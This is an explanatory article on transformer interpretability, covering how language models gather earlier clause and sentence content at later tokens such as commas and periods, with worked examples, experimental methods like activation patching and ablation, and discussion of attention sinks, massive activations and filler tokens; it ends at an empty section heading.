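# How transformers gather earlier text into summary token positions

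## How information moves between token positions in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and lets the computation at one token use information from others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models today are transformers trained to predict the next token. In such a model, some of the content of a clause can collect at a later token, such as the comma or period that follows, and later computation retrieves it from there. This later token's position is called a summary position. Ordinary training can produce summary positions unintentionally, and engineers also create them on purpose by adding "gist tokens" that stand in for a longer span.

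One prompt is enough to explain the machinery. It is a lightly reworded version of one that Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used to study how models keep track of feelings:

> John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible. Mary loves parties, and never misses one. One day, both received an invitation to a grand gala. John feels very

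A competent model continues with "nervous" rather than "excited". The smallest tested model that managed the task was Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, "hates" is at position 2 and the final "very" is at position 34, so information from position 2 has to reach position 34.

### Layers and the residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vectors and never replaces them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ as

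$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ is the output of its feed-forward network, or MLP. The equation omits some rescaling steps. The MLP works on each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. So if "hates" affects the prediction after "very", at least one attention head has moved information from the position of "hates" to a later one.

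The running sum $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that layers read from and write to, where what one layer has written stays unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head typically works with 64 or 128. The residual stream at a comma therefore has room to hold much more than the token's identity. At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Tigges and colleagues measured success on their version of the party prompt by the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous".

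### What an attention head does

An attention head copies information from some positions to another. For each position it multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query at the receiving position is compared with the keys at the positions on offer, and the better the match, the more of that position's value the head copies:

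$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. Dividing the scores by the square root of the key dimension $d_k$ keeps them from growing as $d_k$ increases. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would otherwise push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish. The matrix $W_O$ turns the weighted average into the vector $h_i$ that the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. $M$ is a mask, which the next part explains.

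Suppose a head at "very" has a query that matches words for liking and disliking, and it gives "hates" a weight of 0.7. The head's weighted average then includes 0.7 times the value vector of "hates", which shifts the prediction. The query and key matrices determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable.

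A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when it finds no match. The attention often goes to a token with a very small value vector, frequently the first in the text, so the head copies very little. Such a position is called an attention sink. A comma that receives a lot of attention might store content or might only be a sink.

### The causal mask and the comma

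A model that learns by predicting the next token must not be able to read that token in advance. The causal mask prevents this by setting $M_{ij}$ to zero when position $j$ is at or before position $i$, and to minus infinity when $j$ comes later. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get no weight.

| Position | Token | Text the position can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | John |
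| 2 | hates | John hates |
| 3 | parties | John hates parties |
| 4 | , | John hates parties, |
| 10 | . | the whole first sentence, with its period |

Position 1 can never hold information about John's dislike of parties, however many layers the model has. Position 3 has access to all three words, but the clause could still continue ("parties that last past midnight"). The comma is the first position with access to both the whole clause and the sign that it has ended, and the period is the equivalent position for the sentence. BERT, a 2018 language model without a causal mask, has a precursor that was designed for this purpose, a classification token whose vector is trained to represent the whole input.

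The first position that can attend to a whole phrase does not necessarily summarize it. Geva and colleagues studied multi-token names, such as "Beats Music", in prompts that ask for a fact about the named thing. Within a name, only the last token can attend to all the others. The researchers converted the residual stream at various positions into vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 related to the subject. In the upper layers, the share was close to half at the name's last token, well above the share at the token right after the name. So information about a name gathers at its last token. Only experiments can settle whether a clause's information gathers at its last word, at the punctuation, or at both.

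The mask also prevents later text from altering the residual stream at the comma. That stream is the same whether the prompt ends with "John feels very" or "Mary feels very", so what the model gathers at the comma cannot depend on whose feelings it will have to predict.

### The KV cache

When a model generates text, the keys and values at earlier positions never change, so the software stores them in the KV cache and computes only those of the newest token. This saves a great deal of computation. For each new token, the model computes one query per head and compares it with all of that head's stored keys.

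The price is memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size for one text of $s$ tokens as

$$B = 2\, L\, n_{kv}\, d_h\, s\, w$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads in each, $d_h$ the dimension of a head and $w$ the bytes per number; the factor 2 is there because keys and values both need storing. For Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions, this comes to 327,680 bytes per token at two bytes per number. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB and a million tokens 328 GB, more than four high-end accelerators of 80 GB each can hold. Designs in which several query heads share keys and values lower the cost per token, but growth stays linear in the length of the text. Time suffers as well. According to *MosaicKV* (2026), with the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B attention takes up 84.7% of the time per generated token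 at a context of 128,000 tokens, and 97.9% at a million.

Summarizing earlier text in fewer tokens could save memory. In Llama-3-70B, the four tokens of "John hates parties," occupy about 1.3 MB of cache. If the comma alone carried what later text needs, the other three entries could be dropped, saving three quarters of that memory. Compression methods that simply discard entries must select them before the later text is known. *AnchorKV* (2026) identifies the main failure of such methods as discarding a token that looked useless but that a later query needs. *KV²* (2026), a method for contexts that must serve many later queries, still aims to shrink the cache to well below a tenth of its original size. In an ordinary model, though, the cache keeps "John", "hates" and "parties" alongside the comma, and later heads can read any of them.

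### Two routes to the prediction

The source tokens are the original words of the clause. On the direct route, a head at "very" reads "hates" in one attention step. On the relayed route, a head at the comma first reads "hates" and adds its output to the comma's residual stream. A head at "very" in a later layer then reads the comma.

Relaying information through an intermediate position takes at least two attention steps, the second in a higher layer than the first. This is because all heads in a layer compute their queries, keys and values from the residual stream at the end of the previous layer. If a head writes information at a comma in layer 5, other positions cannot read it until layer 6. A one-layer model therefore cannot relay information this way.

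Elhage and colleagues worked out the arithmetic for models that contain attention and no MLPs. With the attention weights held fixed, two heads in sequence behave like a single "virtual" head whose weight from "very" to "hates" is

$$\sum_m A^{(2)}_{\text{very},\,m}\; A^{(1)}_{m,\,\text{hates}}$$

summed over the intermediate positions $m$. If the first head gives "hates" a weight of 0.6 at the comma and the second gives the comma a weight of 0.5 at "very", the comma contributes 0.3 to this sum. Such combinations mattered little in the small two-layer model that they took apart, and they speculated that larger models would make more use of them. In a full transformer the MLPs at the comma can also rework the content between the two steps, so that what arrives need not resemble the value vector of any single word.

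The second head can copy the relayed content as a value, or the content can be part of the key that determines whether the head reads that position. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found both uses at a single token. In prompts made of labelled example sentences, middle-layer heads write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it. Upper-layer heads then use that class as a key to find the right label, and copy the label's identity as the value.

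Real relays can have more than two steps. On their version of the party prompt, Tigges and colleagues found that the main heads of Pythia-2.8b attended from "very", the last token, mostly to the repeated "John" and to "feels". From those two tokens, heads attended mostly to the comma after "John hates parties", and less to the words of the clause. One head in layer 12 reads from the comma and writes to the repeated name and "feels". Another in layer 22 reads from the last position almost only to "feels". Information therefore moves from the clause to the comma, then to "feels", then to "very", though some is also read directly from the words of the clause. Tigges and colleagues did not fully trace which heads write to the comma.

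### Four kinds of experiment

Attention weights show how strongly each head attends to each token position, but they can mislead about what matters. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compared attention with causal effect in an encoder, a transformer without a causal mask. The amount of attention tracked the causal effect fairly well across layers (a rank correlation of 0.73) but not across individual heads (0.01). Researchers therefore intervene on the model's activations, the vectors it computes during a run, or train a second model to read them.

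Ablation replaces an activation with zeros or with its average over many texts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes using the average as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning in the network. If ablating the activation at the comma weakens the model's preference for "nervous", the prediction depended on that activation.

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, uses two prompts that differ in one respect, here "John hates parties" and "John loves parties". The experimenter stores the activations from a run on the second prompt, then copies one of them, such as the residual stream at the comma, into a run on the first prompt and checks whether the answer moves towards "excited". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the outcome can depend on the measure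 and on how the two prompts differ.

Attention blocking, or attention knockout, extends the causal mask by setting $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity in every head for chosen pairs of positions and chosen layers. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers of two GPT models, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60%. On the party prompt, one could block "very" from attending to "John", "hates" and "parties" but let it attend to the comma, which would remove the direct path from those words while preserving the indirect path through the comma.

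A decoder probe is a separate model trained to recover information from an activation. The simplest is a linear classifier that takes the vector at the comma and predicts whether the clause contained "hates" or "loves". The most ambitious are trained to reproduce the clause word for word. A probe doesn't change the original run, so it can show that the information is present at the comma but not that the model uses it.

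## What counts as a summary position

The statement that a comma summarizes a clause can mean several things, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others. Let $S$ be the source tokens, $p$ a later position, and $C$ something that the source tokens convey, such as whether John likes parties. There are three separate claims to make about $p$ in a given layer $\ell$:

1. **Presence.** The residual stream at $p$ carries $C$, so that someone who had only this vector could work out $C$.
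2. **Use.** Later positions read $C$ from $p$, and the model's output depends on it.
3. **Replacement.** From layer $\ell$ onwards, positions after $p$ no longer need to read $S$.

A position $p$ counts as a summary position if it meets the conditions of presence and use. It does not also have to meet the condition of replacement, which would make it safe to drop the clause's own cache entries.

A position often contains information that the model doesn't use, because later text cannot change the residual stream at the comma. If the residual stream there encodes John's dislike when the prompt ends with a question about John, it also encodes that dislike when the prompt ends with a question about Mary, which can be answered correctly without it. Whether a model uses a position therefore depends on what the rest of the prompt requires.

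Later heads can use the comma without it replacing the words before it, if they read both. Tigges and colleagues found roughly this in Pythia-2.8b, where the commas mattered about as much as the phrases before them. The comma can also meet the replacement condition when later heads don't read it. Once the position at "feels" holds John's attitude, the upper layers can do without "hates" whether or not they read the comma.

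### Which experiment tests which claim

A decoder probe tests whether information is present at a token position, but a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a linear classifier can miss what the model encodes in a more complicated way.

The best way to test whether the model uses information about $C$ at the comma is to patch the comma's activations between two prompts that differ only in $C$. If the answer changes to match the prompt the activations came from, later computation has read $C$ from the comma. Ablation is a weaker test because it also removes everything else at that position.

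To test replacement, the experimenter blocks later positions from attending to $S$ but still lets $p$ attend to it. If the model still gives the same answer, a second run should also block $p$ from attending to $S$. If the answer still doesn't change, it must have come through some other position.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) ran several of these tests on the same punctuation marks. Their models read short facts and rules and then answered a question about them. In the necessity test, the researchers set one layer's output to zero only at the periods, the question mark or both. In the sufficiency test, they kept the output at the punctuation and set it to zero everywhere else. In the interchange test, which is stricter for a single token, they took the activation at the period after "Ben is purple", put it at the period after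 "Dave is nice", and asked "Is Ben purple?" The text receiving the activation didn't mention Ben before the question, so the model could answer correctly only if the period's activation carried the fact. The necessity and sufficiency results differed between models and between layers of the same model.

A sufficiency result applies from the tested layer onwards. If a model still answers well when only the punctuation is kept after layer 7, the earlier layers may have used every word of the text. The result shows that the transfer was complete by then, but not when it happened or how many steps it took.

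### A toy example

Two experimenters can report very different effects for the same head and the same comma. Suppose the head gives 0.6 of its attention to a phrase, treated as one position, and 0.4 to the comma after it. Let the value at both positions be the number 1, where 1 stands for "likes parties" and −1 for "hates parties". The head's output is then 1.

| Change at the comma | Calculation | Output | Drop |
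|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 | 1.0 | |
| Set the value to 0, keep the attention fixed | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Flip the value to −1, keep the attention fixed | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) | 0.2 | 80% |
| Block attention to the comma and renormalize | (0.6 / 0.6) × 1 | 1.0 | 0% |

Flipping the value changes the output twice as much as zeroing it because flipping removes the correct value and also inserts the opposite one. In general, replacing the comma's value $v$ with $v'$ under fixed attention changes the output by $0.4\,(v' - v)$. Mean ablation can therefore give a different result from both. If three quarters of the averaged texts are positive, the average value is 0.5 and the output drops by 20%.

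Blocking attention to the comma has no effect here because the softmax shifts the comma's share of attention to the phrase, which carries the same information. Blocking the phrase instead would also have no effect, since either position is sufficient. Yet the comma supplied 40% of the output in the normal run, so a blocking experiment with no effect shows only that the model has an alternative to the comma, not that it doesn't use the comma.

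The result also depends on whether the experimenter holds attention fixed. Changing the whole residual stream at the comma changes its key as well as its value, so the head may attend to it less. If the comma's weight fell to 0.1, flipping it would give 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, a drop of 20% instead of the table's 80%. Tigges and colleagues therefore froze the attention pattern before patching, so that the model could not stop attending to the commas. Patching with frozen attention measures how much the head takes from the comma in a normal run, but not how well the model would perform without the comma.

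### Attention sinks

An attention sink can resemble a summary position because it receives a lot of attention and the model can fail without it. The term comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run models on very long texts while keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache, but when they tried this with Llama-2-13B and a cache of 1,024 tokens, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens of the text and 1,020 recent ones, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens at the start of the text, but their content made little difference.

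In the toy example, a sink is a comma with a value of 0. The head's normal output is 0.6, and zeroing the value changes nothing. But blocking the comma raises the output to 1.0, because the phrase now gets all the attention. Removing a sink can therefore disturb every head that relied on it, even though no content is lost.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, explain how a token can attract attention but contribute little. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token has a much larger residual stream than other tokens but much smaller keys and values. It attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. The researchers counted a head as having an attention sink if it gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on natural text, and 91% still had one on random tokens, where there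 is nothing to summarize. Sinks did not appear when the researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one.

Sinks seem useful as a way for a head to do nothing. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in Gemma 7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token had the smallest value vector in the sequence, and the apostrophe had the largest. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B put almost 80% of its attention on the start token. The researchers argue that attention to the start token limits how much tokens mix. When they changed one word of a text given to Gemma 7B, the change spread further through the other positions if the start token was missing.

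### Massive activations at delimiters

Sinks at the start of a text are easy to exclude, since the first token cannot summarize anything that comes after it. Sinks at periods are harder to exclude. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few numbers in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,000, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. These large values occur at the first token and at the first period or line break, and draw attention there.

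Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear cut its average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over many texts, which is called mean ablation, left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore depends heavily on these activations, but their values are almost the same for every text and carry no information about the sentence before the period. An experimenter who zeroed the first period in this model might conclude that it holds a vital summary, when zeroing had only removed a constant. Mean ablation avoids this mistake because it keeps the constant in place.

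*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing massive activations does severe damage in some models and little or none in others. Their location also varies by model. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only at the first token in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, but also at commas and words such as "and" and "of" in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B. The prompt format can affect where they appear. In an example from *House of Cards* (2024), the first period in Mistral-7B carries massive activations only when the text has no start token at the front.

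Massive activations also make a position harder for attention heads to read. Before a layer's heads compute their queries, keys and values, most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size. If a vector has 4,096 numbers that are all about 0.2, rescaling turns each of them into roughly 1. If one of the numbers is 2,000 instead, rescaling turns it into 64 and the others into about 0.006. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that real tokens with massive activations are almost identical after rescaling. Clause content at a period with massive activations could therefore still be in the residual stream, where a probe might find it, but the heads in those layers would hardly be able to read it.

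The same researchers traced how periods and line breaks get into this state. In the first layers, these tokens attend mostly to themselves, regardless of the text before them. The first token does the same because it has nothing else to attend to. An early MLP then amplifies this pattern into massive activations, which last until a late layer cancels them. This is nearly the opposite of what a summary requires, because a period that attends mainly to itself takes in little from the rest of the sentence.

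Not every sink depends on massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an extra rescaling step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Boundary tokens can also draw extra attention without unusually large activations. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), they received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens, but their median magnitude in the dimensions where massive activations occur was 0.71, against 0.73 for content tokens. The paper classifies them as local sinks, but this much extra attention would also fit a summary position.

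Activation patching distinguishes summary positions from attention sinks. Copying a summary position's activation from one prompt into another should change the model's answer, while copying a sink's activation should change little because it is much the same in both prompts.

Researchers have disagreed over this distinction in image models too. Some of these models have extra "register" tokens, which their inventors thought might gather information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the registers held values that did not depend on the image, and concluded that they worked as fixed biases. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) describes a mixed case in models that read several images at once. The tokens that separate the images receive a lot of attention, as sinks do, but attend mainly to their own image.

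### Weighting attention by value norms

A large attention weight shows where a head reads but not how much it copies. A simple correction, which Tigges and colleagues take from earlier work by Kobayashi and others, is to multiply the weight by the length of the value vector:

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert$$

Suppose a head gives the start token a weight of 0.8 and a comma 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths 0.05 and 1. The start token's raw weight is four times the comma's, but multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector gives 0.04 and 0.2, so the comma contributes five times as much. This calculation screens out the typical sink, which has a high weight but a short value vector. On the party prompt, the preference for the comma that Tigges and colleagues reported holds for both the raw and the multiplied weights.

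Value-weighted attention has limits as a correction, because a long value vector isn't necessarily informative. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations add nearly constant terms to the output of attention, and a constant term can be large without being informative. The value vector at a comma may mostly represent that the token is a comma. The output matrix $W_O$ can also shrink a long vector or turn it in a direction that no later layer uses. Value-weighted attention is therefore a good way to choose which positions to patch, but it can't replace patching.

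### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. They can improve a model's answers, perhaps by holding a summary or perhaps just by giving the model more positions to compute in. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small, 34-million-parameter model to decide whether any three items in a list of digit groups add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The model reached 100% with dots and failed without them. Its training was meant to teach a method in which each dot adds up one pair of items, the next layer looks for a third item that completes the sum, and the last token checks all the dots. The model learned to use the dots only from training data that spelled out steps of this kind, and commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

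That has changed with larger models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72% without any special training. With filler, the answer position attended less to the question and more to the dots, and the dots attended to the question. The researchers then copied the cache entries at 100 dots from one question into another with the same number to add but a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

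These dots pass the tests for presence and use, and information reaches the answer through them. But they hold a result that the model worked out from the earlier text, whereas a summary position holds what the text said. The prompt never mentions 35, Mozart's age at death; the model recalled it and stored it at the dots. The distinction is not sharp, because Brauer and colleagues also found intermediate results at filler positions when the model was solving equations, where the prompt contained everything needed.

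Meaningless tokens can help even where they cannot hold any information about the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put long rows of slashes before the question, where the causal mask prevents the slashes from attending to it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on a set of competition problems still rose from 17.6% to 22.8%. They argue that the slashes take a little attention away from the other tokens and add nearly the same vector everywhere, so a head's output changes from $h$ to roughly $\lambda h + b$, with $\lambda$ below one. This alters the activations in the first MLP without adding content. Brauer and colleagues saw no gain on their tasks when the filler came before the question, which supports the view that their dots worked through a different mechanism.

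### Boundary markers and the last token

A period can also carry the simple information that a sentence has ended. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, examined features found in the small model SmolLM2 by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responds to periods and ellipses at the ends of sentences, and another to a range of boundary markers. Such a feature would be active at the end of both "John hates parties." and "John loves parties."

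Later heads may well rely on these boundary markers, for example to identify which sentence a word belongs to. Ablating a period could then hurt the model's performance even if the period stored nothing about the sentence's meaning. Mean ablation doesn't fully solve this problem, since the average may blur different kinds of boundary. Patching between the "hates" and "loves" versions solves it because both have the same boundary in the same place, so only the content changes.

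The last token of the prompt needs separate treatment, because everything that affects the prediction must end up in its final vector. On the party prompt, patching the final vector at "very" from one version to the other would completely change the answer in any model, whether or not the model had used the comma. This includes punctuation that ends a prompt. Chauhan and colleagues' example ends with a question mark, so it is no surprise if keeping the question mark alone is enough in the final layers. A period in the middle of the text is better evidence of a summary position, because the architecture doesn't require the answer to pass through it.

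## Evidence that commas and periods hold clause and sentence information

The idea that commas and periods collect content from earlier text comes from research by Tigges and colleagues on how language models represent positive and negative sentiment. When they traced this information to the prediction, they found that some of it passed through tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas, periods and certain nouns. They called this pattern the "summarization motif".

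### One direction for sentiment

Several of their experiments rely on a single direction in the residual stream. If $d$ is a vector of length one in this direction and $x$ is the residual stream at some position, then $x \cdot d$ tends to be high for positive words and low for negative ones. The simplest method for finding the direction is to average the vectors of positive adjectives, such as "fantastic", and subtract the average for negative ones, such as "dreadful". The most elaborate of the five methods they tried, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to look for the direction that changes the model's answers most when patched. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, all five methods produced similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. None of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

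Directional patching replaces only this one number. If $\tilde{x}$ is the activation from the other prompt, the patched activation is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d + (\tilde{x} \cdot d)\,d$$

and everything else at the position stays as it was. On phrases from film reviews, patching the searched direction in one layer of Pythia-1.4b flipped up to 53.5% of the answers, while a random direction flipped 0.6%. The direction from simple subtraction managed only 17.4%. Tigges and colleagues warn that the search can fit itself too closely to one dataset, so the larger figure needs some caution.

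### A noun that summarizes a short review

When GPT-2 small completes the prompt "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", some heads at the final "is" read "horrible" and "hated" directly. The second "movie", just before "is", also contributes to the completion.

Tigges and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another specific component, to identify nine heads. Two heads in layer 7 read the adjective and the verb and write to the second "movie". At "is", a head in layer 8 reads mainly from "movie", and a head in layer 9 reads from "movie", the adjective and the verb. When the researchers patched what the two layer-7 heads passed to the heads in layers 8 and 9, the logit difference changed by 7% and 4%. The same heads had no such effect at other positions.

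These effects are small, so most of the information in this prompt travels by the direct route. A comma, a period and a colon also appear between the adjective and the second "movie", but none of them mattered as an intermediate position. Information can therefore collect at a noun without passing through nearby punctuation. It may collect at "movie" here because the word names the thing under review and comes right before the model has to answer.

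### Commas in the party prompt

The party prompt is harder because the model has to track which of two people holds which of two opposite attitudes. Attention patterns in Pythia-2.8b suggested that the model was drawing information from the commas. To measure how much, Tigges and colleagues replaced the value vectors at the commas, at the words before them, or at both with those from a prompt in which the likes and dislikes were reversed. They kept the attention pattern frozen.

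| Patched values | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Words and commas | −75% |
| Words only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The two commas had almost the same effect as the two phrases before them. The separate effects also add up to the joint effect. This is expected within a single head, because the output is a weighted sum of values when attention is frozen. It also holds for the whole model, which suggests that the later layers handled the two contributions more or less independently.

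Some attention heads reacted mainly when the words changed, others mainly when the commas changed, and one reacted strongly to both. Tigges and colleagues say this suggests, but does not establish, that reading summaries could be a separate ability from a general tendency to attend to emotional words.

The experiment does not show that the comma is special compared with other tokens after the verb. The words-only patch covers both "hates" and "parties", and because "parties" comes after the verb, it could have collected the same information as the comma. Some of the 38% may therefore come from relayed information. The test also leaves "avoids them whenever possible" unchanged, though this phrase repeats the same attitude. The commas' 37% is a good measure of what later heads take from the commas, but it does not divide the whole computation into direct and relayed parts.

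### The effect of distance

Punctuation might matter more when the original words are further away. To test this, Tigges and colleagues ended each statement with a period ("John loves parties.") and inserted irrelevant text after it, such as a remark about John's red hat. They compared the effect of patching the periods with that of patching the phrases before them. The last column below converts their ratio $r$ into a share, $r/(1+r)$, assuming the two effects add up as they did for the commas.

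| Irrelevant tokens after each statement | Period effect divided by phrase effect | Periods' share of the combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

With 22 extra tokens, the periods mattered 15% more than the phrases. The ratio rises steadily, but this could be because the periods gain influence or because the phrases lose it, and these figures can't be used to tell which. Besides adding distance, the inserted sentences refer back to John ("He has a red hat"), which gives the model new places to store his attitude.

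Without any filler, the period had less than a third of the phrase's effect, while the comma in the original prompt had about the same effect as its phrase (37 against 38). A small change in wording can therefore alter the role of punctuation as much as twenty tokens of distance can.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts, and call their result a first step. Four measurements over 22 tokens in one model cannot support a much stronger claim. Texts of many thousands of tokens have many more intermediate positions, and the model could copy content forward several times before using it.

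### Real film reviews

Toy prompts repeat the same sentence structure, so Tigges and colleagues also used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews that people have labelled for sentiment. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and had Pythia-2.8b continue the text. They kept only reviews that the model classified correctly and that contained at least one comma, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they removed information, either from every token or only from the commas, and measured how much accuracy fell.

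| Intervention | Fall in accuracy | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at all tokens | 38 points | 71% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas | 18 points | 18% |
| Replace the whole comma activation with the average comma | 19 points | 17% |
| Remove random directions at all tokens | under 1 point | under 1% |

The paper's abstract reports these results as percentages of above-chance accuracy. Guessing between two possible answers gives 50% accuracy, which leaves 50 points above chance. A fall of 38 points is 76% of that, and a fall of 18 points is 36%. Dividing 36% by 76% gives 47%, which is the basis for the claim that commas account for nearly half of the effect.

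Measured by logit difference, the commas' share is much smaller, at 18 out of 71, or about a quarter. The two measures differ because accuracy changes only when the model's answer does. A small shift can reverse the answer if the correct one leads by 0.2, but not if it leads by 5. Removing the sentiment information at commas may have reversed many close decisions without weakening the model's preference much overall. The logit difference reflects every change in the strength of that preference, so a quarter is the better estimate of how much the commas contributed on average.

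The 50% baseline is also a simplification. A classification counted as correct only if the answer word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so a model that was no longer performing the task could score below 50%. A lower baseline would reduce both the 76% and the 36% but not change their ratio.

Neither share is an exact fraction of the information. When sentiment is removed from the commas, later heads can still take it from the words. Removing the direction at all tokens also removes it at the last token, which every route must pass through.

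The third row is a mean ablation, so the loss cannot come from anything that all commas share, such as a role as an attention sink. This ablation did about as much damage as removing one direction, so almost everything the commas contributed to this task lay along that direction. For classifying a review, the commas supplied little more than a number on a scale from negative to positive. They may hold other content, but the model doesn't need it for this task.

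The experiment lacks a comparison with other positions, such as a test that removes sentiment at an equal number of articles or nouns. The random directions show only that the choice of direction matters. The researchers did not ensure that the commas came at the ends of emotional phrases, which they think makes the size of the effect more striking. Many ordinary words in the middle of a review may still carry a similar amount of sentiment.

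### Facts and rules

Sentiment is unusually simple to summarize, since a single number can capture much of it. A logical rule such as "Tall people are round" is harder, because the model has to track which property implies which. A 2024 workshop paper by Chauhan and Geiger, *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, extended the idea to logical rules. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, meaning they trained the existing model further, on RuleTaker, a dataset of short facts and rules with questions about what follows from them. They found that crucial information about sentences and rules gathered at the periods. Geiger also co-wrote the sentiment study, so the two findings are not fully independent.

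*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study whose tests the previous section described, compared three models. A typical prompt is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the model answers true, false or unknown. Before fine-tuning, the models got between 27% and 45% right, and worked examples in the prompt barely helped. After fine-tuning, they got 93% to 96% right.

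The main result is that periods and question marks, taken together, were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek-Coder's 24, and none of Gemma's. But the separate tests on GPT-2 change how to interpret the result in its five layers. Layers are numbered from 0 here.

| Token in GPT-2 | Layers where it is necessary | Layers where it is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
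| Question mark alone | 4 and 7 to 11 | 4 and 7 to 11 |
| Periods alone | 0 to 4 | 7 |

The main result, for layers 7 to 11, is evidence about the question mark, which passes both tests by itself in all of these layers. The evidence for periods in the middle of the text is that the model needs them up to layer 4 and that they can support the answer by themselves at layer 7.

The question mark may matter only because it is the last token, where the model produces its answer. Chauhan and colleagues do not say which position they take the answer from, but their example prompts end with the question mark. The results from layer 7 onwards may therefore reflect the end of the computation rather than a summary the model stored earlier.

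DeepSeek doesn't fit this explanation neatly because its punctuation was sufficient but not necessary in the last layer, and a position that alone determines the answer should be both. One possible reason is that a model with a zeroed final vector always gives the same answer, which may often be correct. Chauhan and colleagues describe accuracy in these tests as high or low without giving a cut-off.

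### Problems with zeroing

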